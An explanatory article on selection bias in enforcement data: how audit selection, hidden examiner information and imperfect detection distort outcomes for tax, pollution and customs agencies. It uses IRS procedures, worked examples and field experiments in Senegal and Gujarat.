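# Selection bias in enforcement data: learning from outcomes observed only for audited cases

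## How audits produce outcomes for only some cases

Selection bias in enforcement data is the error that arises when an agency treats the cases it chose to check as representative of all the cases it oversees. An audit here means any official check that establishes whether a case broke the rules, including tax examinations, inspections and benefit investigations. A tax office receives a return from everyone who files, but it learns whether a return was correct only by auditing it. Benefit agencies, environmental inspectorates and customs services also depend on audits to learn whether a case broke the rules. Auditors are scarce, and agencies mostly send them to cases that look suspicious, so agencies have outcomes for only a small, unusual share of cases.

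Missing outcomes matter more as agencies train statistical models on audit records. Risk models use past audits to score cases by how likely or how large a violation is. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS uses AI in audit selection, among other areas. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, recommends using audit results to monitor and refine the selection models. FedScoop reported that IRS officials expect a smaller enforcement staff to carry out fewer audits, which would leave less data for training.

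### One tax return, from filing to closure

The IRS publishes enough of its procedure for an outsider to follow a return through it. A taxpayer files a return listing income, deductions and credits. Employers and other third parties separately report the income they paid and the tax they withheld. *Compliance presence*, the enforcement chapter of the IRS's annual Data Book, describes how the agency matches these reports against returns.

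Next a computer scores the return. The formula, which the IRS calls the discriminant function or DIF, gives weights to certain characteristics of the return and adds them up. According to the IRS's *Section 12* (2023), a guide to its processing codes, returns are ranked from highest to lowest score, and a higher score means a higher probability of a significant tax change. The IRS's *The Examination (Audit) Process* says the scores are based on "past IRS experience with similar returns", so earlier audits affect which returns score high. The IRS keeps the formula's details confidential. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) describes the historical approach as a form of linear discriminant analysis, a classic method for separating two groups with a weighted sum.

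Examiners working as "classifiers" go through the returns in descending order of score and decide which to audit and on which items, so a high score does not by itself lead to an audit. Under the IRS manual for this step, *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026), they may look at reports of cash transactions above $10,000, property deeds, boat and aircraft registrations, professional licences and the internet. They must also consider whether the declared income could support the taxpayer's apparent lifestyle. They see the results of earlier audits, and if one of the last two years' audits ended without any change, they may select the return only for issues that audit did not cover.

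Classifiers record much less than they look at. For a return they select, they mark the issues on a checksheet, preferably no more than three, with room for a remark such as "possible personal expenses being deducted". For a return they do not select, they enter a reason code. One code means that nothing looked large, unusual or questionable; others mean that the tax at stake was trivial, the debt would be hard to collect, or too little time remained. Under the manual, classifiers should also accept a return with promising issues if those issues would not yield a significant adjustment. Marking a return "accepted as filed" is therefore a decision about how to use staff and does not certify that the return was correct.

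In fiscal year 2013, 1,552,714 individual returns scored above the IRS's threshold for possible audit, according to GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015). Classifiers reviewed 151,836 of them and sent 138,886 on for assignment. The IRS selected 77,446 for field audit, about 5% of those the computer had flagged. Local managers chose returns partly according to which auditors were available. When they screened a return out of this main stream of field audits, they had to stamp it but did not have to give a reason.

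Returns are also selected for audit for reasons other than their scores. About half of the field audits that the IRS's small-business division closed in fiscal 2014 began when an examiner working on one audit opened the same taxpayer's other years or a related taxpayer's return. The DIF workstream accounted for a little over 22%, and referrals from IRS staff, other agencies and the public for nearly 7%. A two-digit source code on each file records how the return was selected, and one of the codes marks the small set of audits that the IRS draws at random to measure compliance.

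The examination follows, sometimes by post and about a single item, sometimes face to face. The examiner logs each issue in a database, following the rules in IRS's *Examination Operational Automation Database (EOAD)* (2024). Each entry gives the amount on the return, the amount after examination, the amount the taxpayer agrees to, and a code for the reason. Examiners can add issues that the classifier did not mark, but a line that neither of them picked has no entry. If examiners drop an issue without examining it, they are instructed to enter the figure from the return in both amount fields. Only the reason code then distinguishes it from an issue that passed inspection, and nobody reviews the entries to correct mistakes.

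An audit ends with no change, with the taxpayer agreeing to a change, or with the taxpayer disagreeing. The IRS defines "no change" as an audit in which the taxpayer substantiated every item under review, so other items on the return may still be wrong. Taxpayers can appeal, so the amount at closure may not be final. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Italy 5% of audited sole proprietors appeal and another 37% neither pay nor appeal in time. An agency learning from its audits therefore has to choose whether to use the tax it assessed or the tax it collected as the outcome.

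The IRS audits few returns. In fiscal 2025 it closed 497,621 audits and processed 271.4 million returns and other forms, or roughly 545 documents for every audit. Audit rates vary a great deal with income. For tax year 2021, the agency audited 6.6% of individuals who reported $10 million or more and 0.9% of those who reported between $1 million and $5 million.

### Benefits, pollution and customs

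Some benefit checks rely less on human judgment. The Earned Income Tax Credit is a payment to low-income working families made through the tax system. A rules-based computer program picked more than 77% of the audits of this credit that the IRS's small-business division closed in fiscal 2014, and according to GAO the IRS considered further review of those cases unnecessary. Nearly all the reasons for choosing them are in the data. A benefit office that acts on a neighbour's tip is closer to the field audit, because it chooses whom to visit based on information that isn't on the claim form.

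An environmental inspectorate has a permit for every plant, but findings only for the plants whose discharge an inspector sampled. Those findings can become outdated, since a plant that complied in March may not comply in June. Customs officers have a declaration for each consignment but open only a few, and once the goods have left the port, officers can rarely inspect them. A tax office can audit a return years after it was filed. The Italian agency has five years to do so, and the return does not change in the meantime, so a return listed as unaudited may still be audited within that period. Battaglini and colleagues studied 19 million of these returns and 405,115 audits.

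### Notation and the selective labels problem

A little notation makes the gap exact. Write X for what the data record about a case before any audit, such as the lines of the return, the sector and the score. U is information that bears on the case but is not in the data: the boat in the driveway, the tip, the classifier's hunch. D is 1 if the agency audits the case and 0 if it does not. Y* is the true outcome, 1 if the case really broke the rules and 0 if it did not. Y is the recorded outcome, which exists only for audited cases. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the same symbols and define

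Y = Y* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0.

The definition assumes that auditors learn the truth about every case they check, but in practice they do not always do so. It also needs a rule for what counts as a violation. Black and colleagues count a return as a misreport when it understates the tax by more than $200, while Battaglini and colleagues use no threshold and predict the amount of evaded tax.

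The audit probability, P(D = 1 | X), is the chance that the agency audits a case with characteristics X. The agency wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), the share of violators among all cases with those characteristics. Its file gives P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the share among those it audited. The two shares can differ because D may depend on U as well as X, and U may be related to Y*. A larger file of the same kind does not help. Chen and colleagues show that, as the data grow, a model's error rate on labelled cases converges to its error rate on the labelled part of the population, which may differ from its error rate on the whole population.

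Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome that a model is meant to predict, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases have one. Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail, and if the defendant is jailed, the data cannot show whether they would have come back to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018) when they compared an algorithm with judges, and they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to work around it. Economists had studied closely related problems since the 1970s. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) links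 the problem to James Heckman's 1974 model of sample selection and differs from that model mainly in having a yes-or-no outcome. Battaglini and colleagues applied the term to tax audits and warned that the problem is particularly serious if the agency also selects on variables that researchers cannot see.

A lenient inspector who skips an audit creates no label, whereas a lenient judge creates one by releasing the defendant. Audit labels therefore come mostly from people the agency suspected, and bail labels come from people judges thought fairly safe. If those judgments are any good, audit records make taxpayers as a whole look less compliant than they are, while bail records make defendants as a whole look safer than they are. An unaudited return already contains a violation or does not, and the agency could still find out by auditing it next year, but nobody can observe whether a jailed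 defendant would have skipped court.

### An example with 10,000 returns

Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 returns and records only each return's type, X, which is either A or B. Some returns also carry a warning sign, U, such as a boat the filer could not have bought on the declared income. Examiners notice the sign when they look at a return, but the data don't record it. Half of the returns with the sign break the rules, as do 5% of the rest. In type A, the office selects mostly by the sign, auditing 160 returns that have it and 40 that do not. In type B, it audits 200 returns at random. Assume for now that every audit correctly determines whether a return breaks the rules.

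| Returns | Number | Break the rules | Audited | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with warning sign | 800 | 400 | 160 | 80 |
| A, without | 7,200 | 360 | 40 | 2 |
| A, all | 8,000 | 760 (9.5%) | 200 | 82 (41% of audits) |
| B, with warning sign | 400 | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| B, without | 1,600 | 80 | 160 | 8 |
| B, all | 2,000 | 280 (14%) | 200 | 28 (14% of audits) |
| Both types | 10,000 | 1,040 (10.4%) | 400 | 110 (27.5% of audits) |

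The B audits cover 40 returns with the warning sign and 160 without, the average split under a lottery. The office's data omit the table's rows that divide returns by warning sign and its column of returns that break the rules. For type A, the data show only 8,000 returns, 200 audits and 82 violations found. For type B, they show 2,000 returns, 200 audits and 28 violations found. They also include the totals across both types.

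Type B has the higher rate of violations, 14% against 9.5% for type A, but the audit results make type A look almost three times as bad. The hit rate, the share of audits that find a violation, is 41% for A and 14% for B. A's hit rate is high only because examiners looked for the sign when choosing which type A returns to audit. The audit probabilities are 2.5% for A and 10% for B. The office knows of 110 of the 1,040 violations in the population, and the other 930 are among the 9,600 returns with no outcome on file.

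Records of this kind can mislead in several distinct ways:

- Examiners may choose cases on information that bears on the outcome but never enters the data, so that audited and unaudited cases look alike on file and differ in fact.
- Some kinds of case may have no chance of an audit, which leaves no outcomes from which to learn about them.
- An audit can miss a violation, or the examiner can enter the result wrongly.
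- An analyst may fill the blanks by counting every unaudited case as compliant.
- When an agency lets a risk model pick its audits, the model's past scores determine which outcomes are available to train the next version.
- Accuracy figures and comparisons between groups of people describe only the audited cases if analysts compute them from audited cases alone.

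## Selection on recorded and unrecorded information

In the 10,000-return example, the audit results are accurate for type B, which the office audited at random, but inaccurate for type A, where examiners looked for the unrecorded warning sign when choosing returns. Many remedies for selection bias work when the choice of audits depends only on recorded information but fail when it also depends on unrecorded information such as this sign.

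### Missing at random and overlap

Outcomes are missing at random if, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, being audited is unrelated to the true outcome:

P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0).

The name is confusing because the audits need not be random. A tax office could audit one builder in ten and one dentist in a thousand and still meet the condition, as long as nothing else related to compliance influenced which builders and dentists it picked. Ulichney and Coston (2026) call the same assumption "selection on observables" in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, a paper on evaluating prediction models before deployment.

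Outcomes are missing not at random if audited and unaudited cases with the same recorded characteristics break the rules at different rates. In enforcement, the usual cause is hidden selection, where examiners act on the unrecorded information U. Chen and colleagues point out that standard methods could remove the bias if U were in the data, so hidden selection is partly a record-keeping problem. If the office in the example had recorded the warning sign, it would see 80 violations in 160 audits of type A returns with the sign and 2 in 40 audits of those without it. Applying these rates to all 800 type A returns with the sign and 7,200 without it gives 400 + 360 = 760 violations, the true number.

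Nobody can verify from audit records alone that outcomes are missing at random, because the test would need the outcomes of unaudited cases. Overlap, the requirement that every kind of case has some chance of an audit, P(D = 1 | X) > 0, is easier to check because an analyst can count the audits in each sector or income band. But these counts cover only recorded characteristics, and Chen and colleagues require a positive chance of audit for every combination of X and the unrecorded information U. If an office never audited returns that lacked an unrecorded warning sign, it would violate that requirement, and the audit records would not show it.

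De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption when experts decide which cases get a label. Experts agree on the easy cases, so those cases never enter the training data. They simulated this with records from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The simulated workers left out every report that a model of past decisions gave a 90% or lower chance of investigation, and they were always right to do so. A risk model trained on the remaining reports extrapolated badly to the ones the workers had left out.

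### Covariate shift and changed base rates

Covariate shift can look like hidden selection in audit data. It means that the mix of cases changes while the violation rate for each kind of case stays the same. The example contains some covariate shift, since type A makes up half of the audits but 80% of the returns. That shift alone would do little harm to a model that scores each type separately, because the rate within each type would still be right.

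When only the base rate changes, violations become more or less common overall, but violators as a group look the same as before. Suppose a recession doubles the number of violators from 1,040 to 2,080 without changing their split between the two types. The violation rate then rises from 9.5% to about 19% in type A and from 14% to about 27% in type B. The old scores would be too low for both types, but type B would still rank above type A because the odds of a violation rise by the same factor in each.

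Hidden selection can distort the results for one type of taxpayer but not the other, and so change their ranking. It can also look like a change in behaviour. Ulichney and Coston note that selective labels can make the relationship between recorded characteristics and outcomes appear to shift. If the office in the example began choosing type A taxpayers for audit at random, its hit rate for type A would drop from 41% to about 9.5%, and someone who saw only the file could conclude that type A taxpayers had become more honest.

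### What a model learns from audited cases

For cases with recorded characteristics x, write e(x) for the audit probability, m1(x) for the violation rate among the audited cases and m0(x) for the violation rate among the unaudited ones. Every case is either audited or not, so the overall rate is an average of m1 and m0, weighted by the shares of audited and unaudited cases:

P(Y* = 1 | x) = e(x) m1(x) + (1 − e(x)) m0(x).

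Subtracting both sides from m1(x) gives the error that an analyst makes by using the audited rate for everybody:

m1(x) − P(Y* = 1 | x) = (1 − e(x)) (m1(x) − m0(x)).

The error is zero if the agency audits every case or if m1 equals m0, the missing-at-random condition. When the audit probability e is a few per cent, the error is nearly as large as the gap between m1 and m0. The audit file supplies e and m1, but m0 is known only to lie between 0 and 1. Weighting methods therefore have to assume that m0 equals m1, while bounding methods let m0 vary.

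| Type | Audit probability e | Audited rate m1 | Unaudited rate m0 | True rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 41% | 8.7% | 9.5% | +31.5 points |
| B | 10% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0 |

A risk model trained on audits learns m1, because training minimizes the average error over cases that were all audited. Under the usual squared or logarithmic error, the best prediction for a group of returns that look identical in the data is the share of violators among the audited returns in that group. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the result as a model that estimates something different, the probability of a violation in a case that an expert already thought suspicious. Trained on the example's 400 audits, a model would rank type A above type B, the reverse of the true order.

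The 41% is a good forecast of what examiners will find in type A if they keep choosing returns by the warning sign. It is a poor forecast if the office replaces the examiners' choice with the model's score. Suppose the office audits 200 type A returns because the model ranks them highest, and picks them at random because the model gives every type A return the same score. It should expect to find 19 violations, where the examiners found 82. If it audited 200 type B returns at random instead, it should expect to find 28.

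The example also shows why more audits of the same kind do not help. With 200 type A audits, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 34% to 48%. With ten times as many returns and audits, it would narrow to about 39% to 43%, still centered on the same wrong rate. Extra staff would not correct the error either. If the office audited 1,000 of its 8,000 type A returns in the same proportions, 800 with the sign and 200 without, it would check every type A return that carries the sign and find 410 violations, but the hit rate would still be 41%.

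### How the error depends on who gets audited

The size of the error, and whether it goes up or down, depends on what examiners look for. Four ways of choosing 200 type A returns give four different pictures of the same taxpayers:

| How the office chooses | With sign | Without sign | Violations found | Hit rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only returns with the sign | 200 | 0 | 100 | 50% | +40.5 points |
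| Mostly returns with the sign | 160 | 40 | 82 | 41% | +31.5 points |
| By lot | 20 | 180 | 19 | 9.5% | 0 |
| Only returns without the sign | 0 | 200 | 10 | 5% | −4.5 points |

An office might end up in the last row if people with boats have good advisers, their audits drag on, and managers want cases closed by the end of the year. The IRS has reason codes for skipping a return because the debt would be hard to collect or too little time remains, and skipping returns for these reasons could have the same effect. Such errors are smaller when violations are rare, because the hit rate cannot fall below zero. The records could understate type A's rate by at most 9.5 points but overstate it by as much as 90.5.

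Rankings go wrong when the office selects returns differently in different groups. If examiners had favoured the warning sign in type B as strongly as in type A, auditing 160 returns with the sign and 40 without, they would have found 82 violations, the same number as in type A. Both types would have a hit rate of 41%, and a model would estimate the same rate for both, although type B's true rate is about 1.5 times type A's.

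### Where selection comes from

Selection in Senegal's tax audits came from many sources. Until 2018, inspectors chose all audits themselves. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes how each tax unit proposed a programme at the start of the year. Inspectors followed rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low turnover and recently audited firms. A committee in the director-general's office could reject proposals for full audits, which a team carries out at the firm's premises, or add its own, for example after a denunciation. Inspectors proposed desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, without any particular guideline.

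Selection continued after the list was final. A full audit of a firm with turnover below 1 billion CFA francs (about $2 million) could normally last no more than four months. For about half of the 1,298 firms in the 2019 programme, there is no sign that an inspector ever worked on the case. When inspectors found evasion, they notified the firm of an amount and then negotiated. In the office that handles lawyers, notaries and doctors, the final amount in full audits was on average 57% of the initial amount.

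| Source of selection | Recorded or hidden | What it does to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Recorded, if the data include the fields that the rule uses | A rule that excludes a group leaves no outcomes for it |
| Tips | Mostly hidden | A code may show that a tip arrived, but not what the informant alleged |
| Examiners' judgement | Hidden | Examiners act on signs and local knowledge that nobody enters |
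| Time limits | Partly recorded | Deadlines are on file, but an examiner's guess at how long a case will take is not |
| Office capacity | Recorded, if the data include the office and the date | A staff shortage lowers the audit probability, usually for reasons unrelated to the taxpayer |
| Cases dropped or settled | Mostly hidden | The file may show that an audit never began, or the agreed amount, but seldom why |

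Selection on recorded information can still cause problems if it removes overlap, meaning that some kinds of cases are almost never audited. Senegalese firms with an average turnover below 16 million CFA francs a year, roughly €25,000, had virtually no chance of being picked by inspectors. Turnover is in the data, but a model trained on the inspectors' audits would still have had almost no small firms to learn from. The firms that inspectors picked declared 463 million francs on average, compared with 162 million for all registered firms.

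Informal rules are harder to deal with, since they may depend on recorded fields in ways that only the people applying them know. An earlier version of the Senegal paper, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021), argues that two older studies of sales-tax audits in Tennessee and New Mexico suffered from selection bias because the researchers did not fully know the selection rules. Both studies found signs that the states used informal ones.

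### Do inspectors know things that the data lack?

Hidden selection distorts audit records only if examiners' private judgements are related to violations. If returns with the warning sign had the same violation rate as returns without it, type A's hit rate would still be 9.5%, however closely examiners followed the sign. The more examiners can tell about violations from information missing from the data, the more misleading their records are. Two field experiments offer evidence on how much they can tell.

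*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial covered 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen treatment group, and it had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing which plants to inspect. Treatment plants became only slightly more compliant. In the 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues, the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect treatment plants as control plants, and more than twice as likely to cite them for violating pollution standards, but it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, the plants with emissions five times the standard.

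The regulator's normal inspections were far from random. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers used 10,000 interactions to fit a model of how plants and the regulator respond to each other, then simulated other ways of choosing which plants to inspect. Inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

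The study is good evidence that the regulator's choices are related to pollution, so its ordinary inspection records would overstate pollution among plants in general. It does not show that those choices depend on unrecorded information. The study compares the regulator with a lottery, and the regulator could beat a lottery using only past readings and factory type, which an agency can record. The factor of three comes from a simulation and measures reductions in pollution, not violations found. Duflo and colleagues also concluded that the regulator had poor information on plant pollution, which suggests a limit to how much inspectors knew.

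The Senegal experiment addresses the question more directly by comparing inspectors' choices with a formula's. From 2018, inspectors chose about half of the full audits, and the firms with the highest risk scores filled the other half. Desk audits were also split between inspectors and the score, and in 2018 and 2019 the researchers also drew 364 firms for desk audits at random. The score added up warnings for discrepancies between a firm's declarations and other records, such as customs data and state contracts, and for anomalies relative to similar firms. The researchers set the weights by judgement because few digitised audit results were available for training a model and they wanted inspectors to be able to understand the formula.

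Inspectors selected audits better than the scoring formula did. In the latest version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the formula selected. Those audits detected 47% less evasion than the ones inspectors selected and were less cost-effective. Even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

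The estimated difference has changed considerably between versions. The 2022 paper, which relied on partial outcome data, found similar evasion as a share of turnover under both methods. The September 2025 version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* reported a difference of 18 points, or 89%. Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), reran the code for the current version and reproduced every main table and figure, which confirms the calculations but not the interpretation. The finding that inspectors skipped more of the cases the score selected has held up in every version, so it deserves more confidence than the 47%.

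A better result for inspectors could come from private information, but there are other explanations. Inspectors knew which cases were their own, because the researchers marked all the others "New methods". According to the 2021 version, inspectors receive a share of the fines, so they had a reason to work hardest on the cases they believed in. They also preferred larger firms, and size is recorded, though it does not seem to explain everything. Brockmeyer (2024) reports in an abstract that selection on observables cannot explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the audits selected by the score. But this result is about which audits inspectors chose to do, and distrust of the formula would explain it just as well as private knowledge about the firms.

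The lottery cases in the 2022 paper give a more direct estimate. Among desk audits in the same office, sector and year, inspectors started the random cases about as often as their own, but the random cases they started ended in an adjustment about 15 percentage points less often. If inspectors worked equally hard on both, this gap estimates the error in the identity above, which is how much the hit rate of inspectors' choices overstates the rate among firms in general. They probably did not, since in the 2019 programme they spent about 5 days on a random case and 41 on one of their own, although the second figure includes full audits, which take longer. The estimate also rests on only 119 random audits that inspectors started, and it combines the effects of inspectors' private knowledge and of information anyone could read in the file.

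The strongest sign of inspectors' private knowledge comes from comparing firms that appear in customs or treasury records with firms the tax office knows only from their own declarations. In full audits of firms without outside records, cases selected by the score ended in an adjustment about 11 percentage points less often than cases selected by inspectors. For firms with outside records, the score's cases ended in an adjustment about 10 points more often. This is what one would expect if inspectors know things that the data lack, but have less to add when the data are good. The researchers listed the question in their 2019 registration of the trial, before seeing the results. However, the finding comes from preliminary data, and the pattern was weaker in desk audits.

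Officials do not always have useful information that the data lack. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) used a property-tax census in Senegal to compare valuations by officials and by algorithms with assessors' benchmark valuations. The algorithms' valuations were closer to the benchmark, and the researchers attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. Private information may matter less for valuing houses than for finding unreported sales, because a census can record much of what determines a house's value.

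## Violations that an audit misses or records wrongly

So far, every audit in the 10,000-return example has been accurate. Real auditors miss violations, and sometimes they record violations that never happened. These errors are a separate problem from selection and from entering unaudited cases as compliant, because they occur in cases the agency did audit.

The detection rate, d, is the share of real violations among audited cases that the audit finds. If examiners never record a violation against a compliant taxpayer, the violation rate on file for audited cases with characteristics x is

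P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1) = d(x) m1(x),

where m1(x) is still the true violation rate among the audited cases. Auditing at random makes m1 equal to the rate in the whole population, but it does nothing to d. Suppose the office audits 200 returns of each type at random, and its examiners find every violation in type A but only half of those in type B, perhaps because type B businesses deal in cash.

| Type | True rate | Detection rate | Violations found in 200 random audits | Recorded rate |
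|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5% | 100% | 19 | 9.5% |
| B | 14% | 50% | 14 | 7% |

The random audits now rank the two types in the wrong order, and more random audits would not fix this. If the office audited all 2,000 type B returns, it would find 140 of the 280 violations and still record a rate of 7%. Type B ranks above type A only if examiners find more than about 68% of type B's violations. In the office's ordinary records, where examiners pick type A returns by the warning sign, the two errors combine to make type A look almost six times as bad, because its hit rate is 41% while type B's falls to 7%.

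### How a finished audit can be wrong

In many audits, examiners check only a few lines of a return, so violations on the other lines go unrecorded. The detection rate therefore depends on the kind of audit as well as the kind of taxpayer. If an office audits one group by post and another face to face, part of the difference in their hit rates comes from the method.

Some evasion leaves little trace, such as a builder's cash jobs that no one else reports. Wages are easier to check because employers report them separately. The IRS also bears the burden of proof for unreported income, so an examiner who suspects a violation but can't prove it may have to close the case without recording one.

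Examiners also differ in skill. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, studied random IRS audits from 1982 and 1985, focusing on the 43 examiners in each year who handled at least 15 of the sampled cases. Some found evasion in 25% of their cases and others in more than 90%. Part of that spread comes from differences among the taxpayers they audited, but Feinstein still found large differences between examiners after accounting for this.

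Appeals and negotiations can also change the recorded violation, as in Senegal, where they reduced inspectors' initial claims. A reduction might mean that the inspector was wrong or that the taxpayer bargained well, and the file seldom shows which. Findings recorded before appeal include inspectors' mistakes, while those recorded afterwards may understate violations by taxpayers with good advisers. Wrong findings can greatly distort measured violation rates because most returns are compliant. If examiners wrongly recorded a violation on 5% of type A's compliant returns and nobody appealed, random audits would show a 14% violation rate for type A, the same as type B's true rate.

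### Auditors with a reason to misreport

In Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they chose and paid. An auditor who reported bad readings risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

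The researchers tested a different system with the state regulator, alongside the inspection trial described earlier. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a treatment group for 2009 and 2010. They also assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called backchecks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the backchecks.

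Near the end of the second year, the colleges also ran backchecks at some control plants, where the old system still applied. At those plants, 29% of audit reports showed pollution below the legal standard when the backcheck found it above. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, low enough to comply without standing out. False reports of compliance were 80% less common in the treatment group. The same audit firms reported more accurately at treatment plants than at control plants, so they were capable of accurate work and the old incentives had discouraged it. Treatment plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

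The 29% figure is rough, because the researchers first backchecked control plants whose auditors also worked in the treatment group, and those plants may not be typical of the rest. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central pay, backchecks and bonuses, because every treatment plant got all four. The evidence that the old reports were biased is much stronger, since day-to-day swings in pollution would not explain why readings clustered just below the standard.

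A risk model trained on the old reports would have learned which plants got bad reports, which depended on the auditor as well as the pollution. A backcheck is a second, independent measurement, so it shows how often the first one was wrong. In January 2015, the Gujarat regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to 3ie, the non-profit that supported the study.

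### Detection-controlled estimation

Few agencies can afford to check cases twice. Detection-controlled estimation is a way to estimate the detection rate from a single round of audits, mainly by comparing examiners. One equation gives the probability p that a taxpayer breaks the rules, which depends on characteristics such as income and type of business. A second equation gives the probability q that an examiner finds the violation if there is one, which depends on factors such as who the examiner is.

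In the version that Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, developed, an examiner finds either the whole violation or none of it. A file then shows a violation with probability pq. It shows none if the taxpayer complied or if the examiner missed the violation, which has probability

(1 − p) + p(1 − q) = 1 − pq.

Multiplying these probabilities across all audited cases gives the joint likelihood. The estimates are the coefficients in both equations that together maximize it.

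The 1991 paper allows examiners to find part of the evasion on a return:

evaded amount = X1β1 + ε1, or zero if this is negative;

fraction found = X2β2 + ε2, held between 0 and 1.

X1 describes the taxpayer, and X2 describes the examiner and the complexity of the return. The errors ε1 and ε2 are normally distributed with standard deviations σ1 and σ2, and in the basic model they are independent. The likelihood of a clean file is 1 − Φ(X1β1/σ1)Φ(X2β2/σ2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has the same form as 1 − pq. If a file shows $1,000 of evasion, the taxpayer could have hidden $1,000 and the examiner found all of it, or the taxpayer could have hidden $4,000 and the examiner found a quarter. The likelihood adds up all such combinations.

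Feinstein applied this to 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. Examiners found about half of the evaded income on average, so total evasion was 1.94 times what the audits had detected in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985. When Feinstein let the two errors depend on each other, the 1982 estimates showed that examiners found a larger share of the evasion where taxpayers evaded more. Examiners' detection rates also differed less in these estimates, but still ranged from 40% to 70%.

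### What separates evasion from detection

The data show only the product of the violation rate and the detection rate. Type B's recorded rate of 7% fits a violation rate of 14% with half detected, 7% with all detected, or 70% with a tenth detected. Comparing examiners narrows the possibilities. Suppose two examiners are each randomly assigned 100 type B returns, and each set should contain 14 violations. If the first examiner finds 10 and the second finds 4, the office can conclude that the second finds 40% as many violations as the first, because random assignment makes the two sets alike.

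In the form that the IRS uses, the method assumes that the best examiners find everything, so it recovers only the violations that weaker examiners missed and the best would have found. It raises the estimate of type B's rate from 7% to 10%, which is just enough to restore the correct ranking but still well short of the true 14%. The method would have been little use for Gujarat's old audit system, where almost every auditor had a reason to report low readings.

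The assumed shape of the equations can also determine the missing level, and critics of the method object to this most. Under normal curves, p cannot exceed 100%. If recorded violations level off at 60% among the taxpayers most likely to cheat, the fitted model attributes the other 40% to missed violations. Exponential curves have no such ceiling, and the data identify only relative differences. Feinstein notes that identification of the level formally fails only in the exponential case, but takes this as a warning that levels are less certain than comparisons. Nobody knows the true shape of the curve, so a level that depends on it deserves little trust on its own.

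The estimates also depend on deciding in advance which variables affect only evasion and which affect only detection. Feinstein put the number of forms in a return into the detection equation alone and found, surprisingly, that examiners detected more on complicated returns. Examiners may try harder on these returns, or the returns may contain more evasion, and Feinstein could not test which. Examiner identity is the most plausible variable that affects only detection, but even it fails if managers give the suspicious cases to the best examiners.

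Other results in the 1991 paper are reasons for caution. The best examiners' estimated detection rate ranged from about 75% to over 90% depending on the model. Senior examiners found less than junior examiners in 1982 (37% against 50%) but more in 1985 (52% against 34%). In a model that treated income and deductions separately, examiners found a smaller share of overstated deductions than of hidden income, though deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check.

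### How the method entered the US tax gap

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS used to scale up the results of its random audits with multipliers that came mostly from a 1976 study, in which examiners rechecked some returns using extra information records. Feinstein's method put the total gap for 1987 at $83.7 billion, compared with $84.9 billion using the IRS multipliers. The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ, but both totals include the same amounts for corporations and for people who did not file. Both methods would also miss evasion that neither the extra records nor a good examiner would reveal.

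The IRS later adopted detection-controlled estimation. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the adjustment raised the yearly estimate of underreported individual income tax for 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion. Nearly half of that estimate is therefore tax that no examiner found. GAO also found that the IRS had not analysed what caused the undetected part and publishes no standard errors for the tax gap. The IRS agreed to look into the causes. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the next tax gap update is late while the agency's chief executive reviews the data and methodology.

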